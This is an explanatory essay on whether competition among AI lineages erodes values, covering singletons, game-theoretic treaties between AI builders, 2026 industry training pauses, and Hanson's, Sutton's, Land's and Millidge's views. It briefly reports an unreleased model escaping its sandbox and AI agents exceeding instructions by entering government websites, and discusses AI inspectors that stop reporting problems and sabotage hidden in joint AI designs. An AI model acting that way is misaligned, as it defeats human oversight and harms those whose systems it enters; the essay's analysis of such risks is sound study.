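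The case for lock-in is strongest as a claim about what advanced technology would allow. The first step is to train an AGI that reliably has a complex constitution as its goal, which requires solving the alignment problem. Nobody has solved it yet, so a ruler who attempted lock-in today might permanently establish goals that no one had chosen.

### Bad rulers and early mistakes

Bostrom says the main danger of a singleton is that it puts all the eggs in one basket. If it turns bad, a whole civilisation suffers, rather than one country as with a state. By itself, this doesn't make a singleton worse on average. If any power has a 30% chance of turning bad, the expected loss with ten equal powers is about 30% of the world. With a single power, there is a 30% chance of losing the whole world, which is the same loss on average.

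When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene. Its people can leave, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad singleton lacks these corrections, so its mistakes last longer.

The chance of turning bad may also be higher. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Fear of revolt wouldn't restrain a dictator who could design the population, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime and wouldn't need to be watched.

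Bostrom answers that a singleton doesn't have to be a dictatorship. It could be democratic, or it could enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone. This is a fair reply to the claim that all singletons are tyrannies, but it doesn't show that a struggle to create one would produce the good kind. Bostrom acknowledged that trying could raise the risk of a permanent and oppressive world regime, and he treated what people should do now as a separate question.

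Even well-meaning founders might make the wrong values permanent. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and people with better views replace them. MacAskill extends this idea to moral progress, which may also depend on newcomers who don't inherit all of their elders' opinions. A society that chooses its successors' opinions could lose that source of progress even without a tyrant.

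The founders could instead lock in a way of revising values, or only a few basic prohibitions. Bostrom says a singleton could permit experiments because it would keep the power to step in if one turned out badly. This seems much better than fixing a full set of values at the start, but someone would still have to decide which experiments had turned out badly, and by what standard. MacAskill also warns that a minimal set of shared norms could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in. And because acting late is dangerous, founders are under pressure to begin early, when they know least.

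### Too much control and too little

Carlsmith suggests that to prevent competition that favours bad values, the authorities might have to forbid the creation of certain kinds of agent, or limit how fast others may reproduce, invent, arm themselves or settle space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. But he also sees a real danger in too little control, because someone may create agents that want suffering, or spread a technology that lets a small group destroy everyone else.

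He also warns against comparing competition with one's favourite version of control, since a real attempt may produce something else. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let the best possible future be worth 1. Suppose that open competition would produce 0.4, a good singleton 0.9, and a bad one 0. Trying to create a singleton is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting a good one is above

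0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

If a bad singleton would be worse than an empty universe, at −0.5, the chance of a good one has to be above 64%. If a competitive world would be worth only 0.1, that threshold falls to 43%, or to 11% if a bad singleton would be equal to an empty universe. So people who agree on how likely tyranny is can still disagree about whether to risk it if they differ on how bad a competitive world would be.

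Besides tyranny, Carlsmith worries that a singleton might share the faults of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and have little reason to improve. It might become incompetent, or impose one culture everywhere and stop exploring. But Bostrom argues that a singleton wouldn't necessarily behave like a large human bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine could deliberately maintain a variety of societies and even run contests among designs.

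Slow progress may also matter less to a singleton than to a country with rivals. If there is a limit to what technology can achieve, a slow civilisation still reaches it later, and a delay of 10,000 years is trivial for one that lasts a billion years. But a singleton that stopped learning would never reach the limit and might never find out that its values rested on a mistake.

### Selection inside the singleton

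The contests that keep a singleton inventive also bring selection back inside it. Ministries compete for budgets and factions for posts, and these contests tend to favor those that want to win. Carlsmith points out that selection works at many levels at once, and asks whether a ruler would have to shut all of it down.

Bostrom expected this and had his singleton regulate its own population, taxing some types and banning the most dangerous. But the regulators are part of that population. Suppose a ruling AI employs a million copies of itself as inspectors, lets them learn on the job, and makes new inspectors by copying those who report the fewest problems. Some of these inspectors have well-run districts, but others overlook problems, and they get copied too. After enough rounds, the ruling AI may have a million inspectors who find nothing wrong.

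A single ruling power could considerably weaken selection among its own inspectors by making every new inspector from the stored original. Selection could not build on differences between inspectors, because new inspectors would not inherit them. The ruler would also lose whatever the best inspectors learned, unless they could write it down for newcomers to read. Written advice can be inherited too, so the ruler would have to check it.

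### Rivals from elsewhere

By Bostrom's definition, a world government isn't a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach. A world government with an alien rival would be in the same position as the country that taxed its careless lineage, but with selection acting between civilisations. When someone raised this after Carlsmith's talk, he agreed that a civilisation that had restrained its own growth would lose to power-maximising aliens, or at least get drawn into wasteful arms races with them.

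He guesses that no such aliens are close enough to matter, because life is very rare and the universe is very large. MacAskill is less sure. In Forethought's essay, he estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. That estimate includes cases where they arrive so late that an established civilisation would already hold everything nearby. If defence is easy in space, a singleton could then keep what it had. If attack is easier, it would need to stay as strong as the strongest civilisation it might ever meet, without knowing how strong that was.

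A singleton would at least enter such a contest without having wasted resources on internal races. It could also expand at full speed first and enjoy the results later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians did. But this would restore the pressure to give up whatever slows expansion, including much of what the singleton was supposed to protect.

### A ruler's own successors

According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel defines lock-in as a singleton run by AGI together with values that don't change. The first condition can hold without the second. A world government of AIs could defeat every rival and still come to hold values its founders would have hated.

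A singleton removes two of the processes that change a lineage's values, haste and outside selection. With no rival close behind, it could spend half its resources and a thousand years checking a single successor. But the successor may still differ from its maker in ways that no test reveals, since Salib's builder would face this difficulty even if it were the only AI in the world. Patience helps only if more time and effort would eventually solve the problem. A singleton could also decline to build successors, which competitors can't safely do, but it would then have to manage forever with the abilities it already had.

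A singleton would have no backup if it failed. Suppose that any lineage has an even chance of losing its original values over some long period, whether or not it has rivals. If ten independent lineages started with the same values, the chance that all ten would lose them is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 2 for a singleton. This advantage matters only if the lineages that keep their values also survive competition with the others, and Bostrom argues that they probably wouldn't.

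## The view that agreements among rivals could be enough

Several lineages could survive side by side, each with its values intact, if they agreed not to race each other. None would have to rule the rest. But each would have to rely on the others to keep the agreement, and a game between two builders shows when one can rely on the other.

### To check or to rush

Each builder is designing a successor and can either check the successor's values thoroughly or skip the check and rush. The invented numbers below measure how well each builder does by its own values, counting both how much its lineage gains and how well the successor will use those gains. The first builder's result comes first.

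| | Second builder checks | Second builder rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First builder checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First builder rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a builder does better by rushing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't rush, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both rush and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if neither had rushed. This is negative-sum competition. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a builder that believes the other's promise does best by breaking its own.

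Repetition can change this. Suppose each builder checks for as long as the other does, but rushes forever once the other has rushed. Let *w* be the weight a builder gives to the next round compared with the present one. A weight of 0.5 could mean that it cares half as much about the next round, or that there is only an even chance of having one. Checking forever is worth 3/(1 − w). Rushing brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + w/(1 − w) in total. Checking is at least as good if

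3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 1/3.

At a weight of exactly one third, both choices are worth 4.5. At 0.9, checking is worth 30 and rushing only 13.

Endless punishment is risky, because one false alarm ends the truce for good. False alarms seem likely, since a builder can check carefully and still end up with a bad successor. Under a milder rule, both builders would rush for one round and then go back to checking. This deters cheating only if the weight is at least one half.

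An AI that cares about the distant future might easily meet either condition, but its successor will play the next round. An AI that doubts whether its successor will share its values has less reason to protect that successor's position, so value drift can weaken the agreement meant to prevent it.

The bigger problem is that one round might decide everything. Suppose that a rush has a chance *q* of giving a permanent lead, worth 4 in every later round. Checking then pays only if

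w ≥ 1 / (3(1 − q)).

With an even chance of a permanent lead, the weight has to be at least two thirds. If the chance is above two thirds, no amount of patience is enough, because the rival will probably never be in a position to punish a rush. A patient builder is then especially tempted to rush, since it cares more about the later rounds in which it would be ahead. An agreement also fails in a race with a known last round. Both builders will rush in that round because nobody can punish them afterward, so they have nothing to lose by rushing in the round before, and so on back to the start.

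### Futures that almost nobody would choose

A whole civilisation could fall into the same trap. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction "that almost no one would have chosen". The definition leaves open whether such a future is bad. It excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, because the parties chose them, and markets or elections that people set up on purpose.

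Assadi's historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and won the fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died, or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they replaced, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide agreement to stop.

Competition could determine the long-term future in two ways. Once technology stops advancing, the practices that are winning may go on winning indefinitely. Competition may also change what the competitors want, so that if they later get a chance to stop competing and choose, they choose differently than their ancestors would have. An agreement to prevent value erosion therefore has to come before much erosion has happened, because the parties might not want to sign it later.

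Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors. If nothing else would work, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

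where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is at least 21%. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, even where the others have failed, gets only 0.8%.

That second person may be too optimistic, because the conditions could easily fail together. For example, if technology makes lying easier, it will undermine both treaties and any world government that countries might form voluntarily. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the possibility, which Shulman argued for, that capable agents can compete without changing their values.

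The line between coordination and government is also unclear. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution. A treaty that nobody could break would probably meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

But people sometimes manage shared resources without a ruler, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who were in danger of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats wouldn't interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cut their use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government.

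Both cases had advantages that a race between AI builders lacks. A boat in the wrong place is easier to see than a missing safety check, and one season of cheating would not have given any fisher permanent control of the sea.

### What AIs could add

Rational rivals can fail to reach a deal because they have different information, or because they can't bind themselves to keep it. Assadi illustrates the second problem with two countries that agree on who would probably win a war. If the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid the losses of war. But the stronger country could then use its new territory to demand the rest.

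Deposits held by a third party might help, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. Suppose each builder in the checking game loses its deposit if it rushes. Any deposit above 1 then makes checking the better choice, even in a single round. If inspectors catch only one rush in ten, the deposit has to be above 10. If a rush could bring a permanent lead, the deposit would also have to outweigh that lead.

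AIs might also let each other inspect their plans. If two builders could read each other's code and see that each would check as long as the other did, neither would need to rely on punishment later. Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly for this reason. Assadi doubts it, because AIs built like today's may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. An AI could publish all of its parameters without anyone being able to tell what it would do. (AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read if this won them partners, in which case competition would favour openness.)

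Cryptography may offer a more limited kind of inspection. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a builder could use one to show that it had run a particular test on its successor while keeping the design secret, though the proof would not show whether the test was any good.

Rivals could go further and build something together. Assadi mentions Bostrom and Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", robots that rivals would design jointly to enforce an agreement. Wei Dai has discussed a more radical version, in which AIs merge by replacing themselves with one successor that pursues a combination of their goals. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese systems design a joint AI of this kind.

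Suppose one AI wants libraries and another wants gardens, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 30% of their combined resources. Each can expect 35% of the original total if they fight, but 50% if they build a joint successor that divides everything equally. The merger also prevents fresh demands, since neither AI remains as a separate power.

The makers would have to combine their goals carefully. If they add the goals together, weighted by strength (say 60% for libraries and 40% for gardens), the successor may build only libraries. This happens if the hundredth library is worth as much as the first, and the same is true of gardens, because each unit of resources then scores 0.6 when used for libraries and 0.4 when used for gardens. The weaker AI should insist on a fixed split of resources, or on a lottery that it has a 40% chance of winning.

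Each maker would also have an incentive to sabotage the design. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote harmful code meant to look harmless to expert readers. That year's task was a program for verifying nuclear disarmament, which was supposed to compare an object with a known weapon and report only whether they matched. The winning entry changed how much of the data the program analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons while keeping them. Joint AI design would give a saboteur far more places to hide something than that short program did.

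Two honest makers would still have to find out what their successor wanted, as Salib's lone builder does. They might do this better together, since each would look for errors the other had missed. But if every power merged into one successor, the result would be a singleton, and a mistake in its values would affect everyone. A treaty bot that only polices one rule would leave the powers separate, and a mistake in the bot's values would matter less, as long as the powers could still overrule it.

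### Secret rushing, newcomers and growth for its own sake

The threat of punishment is weaker if nobody notices a rush for a while. If it stays secret for *k* rounds, the cheat collects 4 in each of them, and checking pays only if

w^k ≥ 1/3.

For a delay of five rounds, the weight has to be at least 0.80, and for ten rounds about 0.90. AIs that replaced themselves every week could go through ten generations before human inspectors finished one report. So inspections have to be fast enough to keep up with each new generation, or the agreement has to limit how often AIs replace themselves.

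Builders that never signed are another difficulty. Suppose the signatories' checks make them grow 2% slower per generation than a newcomer that starts at 1% of their size. The newcomer needs about 228 generations to catch up. That gives the signatories time to stop it or offer it terms, if they can find it. They have much less time if the newcomer discovers a better design or copies one of theirs. Enforcement also takes effort from whoever does it but benefits everyone else, so each signatory would prefer to leave it to another.

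Prosperity might make more agreements possible. People usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so the rich have less to gain from taking their neighbours' wealth and more to lose in a fight. Assadi points out that this is a fact about human psychology and may not hold in the future. An AI that values its billionth library as much as its first would not have less to gain from taking more as it got richer.

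Builders with locust-like values are even harder to bring into an agreement. A careful builder's number falls from 3 to 1 when both rush because it ends up with a successor it can't trust. A builder that doesn't care what its successor wants, as long as it grows, loses nothing when both rush, so it has no reason to accept a truce on rushing and isn't deterred by the threat to end one. It might still sign a truce that prevented a war, if a war would leave it smaller. Otherwise the other powers have to contain it by force while they are still stronger.

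### Safety without agreement

These problems would matter little under Assadi's third condition, a strong and lasting advantage for defence. An unconquerable power could keep its libraries or its slow, careful checks however fast its neighbours grew. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, once had such an advantage. They needed no treaty with farmers, who couldn't reach them. That protection ended when ships improved, so the advantage has to survive later inventions.

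Space might eventually offer more permanent protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until nothing in one can affect another. Agents with vulnerable values could compete hard until then and enjoy their winnings afterwards, as the Eudaimonians planned to, but they would have to keep their values and stay patient all that time. For AIs on Earth, which share networks and chip factories, strong defence looks much further off than a treaty.

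### Pauses and talks in 2026

AI companies already face a version of the checking game because they use each model to help build the next. In 2026 the two best-known American companies both slowed down, though neither did so under a binding agreement with its rivals.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's greater persistence came with a risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). These pauses show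 that a leading company will stop for a while when it sees a danger in its own systems. They are weaker evidence about whether it would stop to keep an agreement with rivals, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

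The AI Futures Project estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

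These estimates give a rough idea of who could wait without losing their lead. A company that leads by a few months could give up 37 days on its own, but giving up 126 days might use up its lead. American companies could give up that much together, since by Amodei's account their models are up to 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China.

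Roger Dearnaley made the case against stopping alone in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company thinks that AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes things worse. If a pause by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, stopping first is worthwhile only if the chance that the others follow is above

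(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 57%.

The trouble is that every company can reason this way, and they can't all be the safest.

Amodei believes that good examples spread even without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which new employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in the same practices. In the checking game, a reward of more than 1 for checking would have the same effect as the deposit. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy also draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence.

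OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies in September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At the end of November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a proposal for shared standards. It would set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Without a definite threshold, rivals could not tell whether a company had broken the rules, so they could not punish it.

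Outside inspection has made more progress. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards on site, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too. Inspectors like these could one day tell each company whether the others were keeping an agreement.

The governments of the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to check its models or slow down.

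## The view that values should be left to change

Treaties, pauses and world governments are burdensome ways to protect values from competition, and they are justified only if losing those values would be very bad. Hanson, who built the first model of the process, doubts that the loss would be very bad. Some other writers welcome the change, though they disagree about why.

### Hanson's acceptance of change

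In a reply to Alexander's essay, Hanson said he was grateful to be a product of four billion years of natural selection, and accepted that it will go on changing his descendants' values. People's present values came from the same process, so anyone who likes those values has to admit competition sometimes produces good ones. Creatures with brains have existed for at least half a billion years, and Hanson thinks their lives have on average been worth living.

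Hanson also asks what people want to preserve. Hardly anyone minds if their descendants like different songs. But suppose those descendants get so used to communicating by text that they stop talking, and music becomes a niche taste. Hanson wouldn't find this terrible, let alone bad enough to justify putting one AI in charge of everything. Anyone who wants to stop values from changing has to choose how abstract the protected values should be, somewhere between a taste for particular songs and simply wanting to have descendants. Hanson sees no reason why everyone should choose the same level.

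He worries more about a single ruling power. In his view, competition between the largest groups has been the only reliable cure for institutions that decay or destroy themselves, and a world government would have no competitors. He would rather address bad equilibria by testing solutions on a small scale, because a small success makes it easier to persuade everyone else.

Hanson calls the drift he accepts "modest", but he also predicts that his descendants will come to value reproduction directly, and that their values will never need to change after that. This outcome is close to what Bostrom feared. The drift is modest only if creatures who want descendants above all else can still enjoy their lives, as Hanson thought his hardscrapple colonists could.

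In a later essay, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) applies the same attitude to AI. He is responding to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that you can predict little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so it will probably want something strange and kill everyone to get it. Hanson objects that this argument applies too broadly. Selection and culture will also change human descendants, and by the same reasoning nobody could predict what they would want. You could divide any future population into a small "us" and a large, changed "them", and conclude that they will kill us.

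Someone persuaded by the comparison could start to worry about human descendants instead of worrying less about AIs. The comparison also depends on how predictable the changes are. Commenting on a repost of the essay, Falk Lieder argued that evolution's "mistakes" were foreseeable, because a creature that needs sugar will have a crude detector for it, and ice cream will set the detector off. Erich Grunewald replied that this was true of ice cream, but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. If Grunewald is right, an AI lineage could come to value things that nobody would think to test for.

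### Too little selection

Since 2024, Hanson has written a good deal about a danger he calls "cultural drift", meaning cultural change that selection no longer corrects. The term is narrower than value drift, which covers any change in values. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he suggests that "maladaptive culture" may be a better name. He complains that norms are changing fast and that reason isn't driving most of the change.

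*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary of the argument, gives three causes of drift: the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it used to, activism and elite status contests now drive most cultural change, and there is much less selection between good and bad cultures. A village that adopted a harmful custom used to shrink while its neighbours grew. If nearly all the neighbours adopt the custom too, few villages are left to overtake those that have it.

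Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. At 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the last, and after five generations 13% of the population is left. Hanson expects innovation to stop within roughly 50 to 100 years. In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that the present world order will probably collapse unless it radically changes course, and that something more adaptive will replace it.

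Hanson's fear is nearly the opposite of value erosion. He fears that weak selection will let a culture keep habits that ruin it, whereas Bostrom feared that strong selection would remove what people care about. Both could happen to different populations.

Hanson therefore hopes that competition for profit can keep AI cultures adaptive. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that most people don't want capitalism to control much more of human life but seem content to let it run the world of AIs. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or by fearing them so much that they pass laws tying AI values to human culture. He sees what most AI developers call alignment as a possible obstacle to keeping AI cultures adaptive.

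Readers objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to become more adaptive is to exclude people. They also noted that "adaptive" could describe an idea that spreads, a custom that leads people to have more children, or an AI that earns money and so gets copied. These meanings can conflict. Capitalist countries, for example, are very good at earning money but have some of the lowest birth rates. A market in AIs might well correct cultural drift among AIs without doing anything for people.

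### Sutton's case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), thinks that AIs or technologically augmented people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: nobody runs the world according to one agreed plan; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

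Only the first step of Sutton's argument is a claim about politics, and a singleton or a binding treaty would make that step false. The argument shows at most that succession will happen. Sutton agrees that succession could go well or badly, and he gives separate reasons for being glad about it.

One reason is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph. Another is that designed things are the latest of what he calls the four great stages of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as people do when they have children. Designed minds would understand how minds work and could deliberately improve them by building other designed minds. Today's AIs don't fit this description well, which is why Salib's builder has such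 trouble passing on its goal.

Sutton also said people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle much, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the present situation is pretty bad. Patel answered that many Russians before 1917 had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind they were getting.

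Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children. Parents shouldn't plan a daughter's career, but they can teach her to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether everyone shares any values, and proposed another condition, that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. He thinks it is somewhat aggressive to insist that the whole future follow one's own wishes, because other people want different things and this leads to conflict.

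Requiring consent would rule out conquest, but it would do less to prevent erosion. The two builders who skipped their checks to keep up with each other both ended up worse off, even though they acted voluntarily at every step.

In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton argued that some AIs should be more like citizens than tools. Sutton reasoned that people with different goals manage to live together, so AIs' goals don't need to match human ones perfectly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that there are almost no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That claim is hard to accept, given how many species people have driven extinct.

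Sutton's *The future of AI* (2026) similarly calls for decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear. But he told Patel that a future AI might send out copies of itself to learn, then absorb what they had learned, including hidden goals that could take it over. So he thinks a mind should guard against some changes to its values, though he advises humanity to be relaxed about changes to its own.

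Journalists have begun to call people who welcome such a handover "AI successionists". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a Vox definition that includes accepting human extinction. Torres argues that the label hides a larger group who want posthumans to replace our species but insist on becoming those posthumans themselves. Others are resigned to a handover. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option.

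### Land and the pill

Most work on AI risk assumes what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, so a superintelligence could have the goal of making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Land rejects this. In an essay quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land argues that values come from within intelligence and don't direct it from outside. His examples are Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Omohundro treated these as means, but Land treats them as the only ends that matter. In his view, a lineage that loses its other goals but keeps growing in intelligence has lost nothing important.

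In Land's best-known illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence, but warns him that it may change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only a mind that has taken the pill could think the change through. Land says the choice comes down to whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to what is right. He thinks any answer except "no" is self-contradictory and can't last.

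Gandhi has more than two options, though. He could take a tenth of a pill and see whether he still objects to violence, or let a friend try it first. One of the drives Omohundro listed is to protect one's present goals, which is a reason to refuse. Perhaps refusal can't last because those who take the pill will outcompete those who don't, but that wouldn't show that they were right to take it.

A defender of Land's view has offered the better argument that a universe of paperclips would be dead, whereas growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can create new kinds of value. Many people would find this attractive. But the argument justifies intelligence by what it produces, so it gives no reason to prefer an intelligence that produces only more of itself.

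### Millidge's case that competition makes values

Accepting Land's position means accepting a future without most of what people now care about. Beren Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that competition may recreate much of it.

Millidge begins with plankton, which compete fiercely for the same sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced the rest. Getting better at one thing uses energy that an organism could have used for another, and each new species creates openings for others. When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Suppose a type of AI grows 4% faster than its rivals while it is rare, and loses one percentage point of this advantage for every 10% of the population it makes up. It stops gaining share once it reaches 40%,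 so the other types survive.

Diversity doesn't guarantee kindness. Millidge explains kindness by arguing that a group that works together beats individuals who don't, so competition among humans' ancestors favoured whatever held groups together. Affection bonds allies, anger leads people to punish cheats, and even envy helps, by making people resist anyone who grows too powerful to restrain. Societies later turned these drives into teachable ideas such as justice, charity and duty. Alexander thought that spare resources protect such values from competition. Millidge thinks that spare resources mostly let them drift at random, and that competition created them.

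He doesn't claim that this happens everywhere. He gives six conditions:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
- They can gain by trading or working together.
- Cheating is possible, so agents need values that discourage it.
- Agents remember each other and meet again.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules.

AIs could meet some of these better than people do. They may have excellent memories and might exchange thoughts directly instead of putting them into words. But an AI that wants only paperclips has little to trade with one that wants only staplers. Those that can merge may not need to bargain at all, and if they can read each other's minds well enough to prevent cheating, the values that exist to prevent it may disappear. Millidge thinks losing those values might be good.

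The condition about calculation is easy to overlook. Suppose a theft gains 1, getting caught costs 20, and thieves get caught 10% of the time. Stealing then loses 1 on average, so "never steal" is a good rule. Now suppose a cleverer agent can tell which half of cases carry a 1% risk and which half carry a 19% risk. Stealing gains 0.8 on average in the safer cases, so the agent steals in those and not in the others. A society of such agents could look very cooperative, but Millidge says they would only be working out when to defect, and wouldn't have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

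Equal power matters most for people. An AI ten times as strong as each of 100 others still has to behave, because any 11 of them together are stronger. But people might be much weaker than every AI. If they add only 0.1% to a coalition's strength but own 1% of its resources, the other members gain more by taking those resources than they lose by doing without human help. Several readers of the talk made this objection, and one pointed to how humans treat other animals. Another noted that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world of only corporations would be dead.

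An AI that expects stronger successors will soon be weak itself, so it might want a firm custom against robbing the weak before that happens. How well this would protect the weak depends on whether its successors had any reason to keep the custom once they held more power.

Millidge admits he has no good answers for this kind of future. He suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, so they can band together against the occasional paperclip maximiser, and connecting human brains to computers so people can take part.

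### What a world of locusts would contain

If Millidge's conditions fail, competition may favour locust-like agents, which want growth for its own sake. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that their world would contain nothing of value, or a great deal of suffering, but he also thinks people may have underrated such a world.

Such agents would need to build spaceships, outwit each other and keep learning, so their world would contain a lot of intelligence and knowledge. When an audience member asked whether something much simpler, like a virus, could spread just as well, Carlsmith thought it might for a while, but that smart rivals would probably beat it in the end.

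He considers several other goods. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, in which case locusts would have plenty of it, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to say. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, though he is more doubtful about that. Some people think that beauty is just good design. Gazelles fit that view, but missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only moderately so. Locusts would cooperate when it benefited them, which gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. Their world might at least be varied, with strategies constantly changing as they do in an ecosystem, whereas a universe of paperclips would be the same everywhere.

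Carlsmith suggests that people might view a world of unrestrained competition much as they view nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin is at the hopeful extreme. He saw evolution as progress towards God and was confident that no asteroid would interrupt it. Carlsmith thinks such a world is likely enough to be terrible that nobody should simply let it happen.

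His main reason is that two things that have gone together tend to separate when something selects hard for only one of them. Suppose that leisure makes workers more productive up to two hours a day and less productive after that, but makes them happier up to eight. If everyone starts with none, selection for productivity gives them two hours, and both output and happiness rise. An observer might conclude that competition is good for happiness. If everyone starts with eight hours, the same selection cuts them to two, and happiness falls as output rises. If someone then invents a worker that never tires, the most productive amount of leisure falls to zero.

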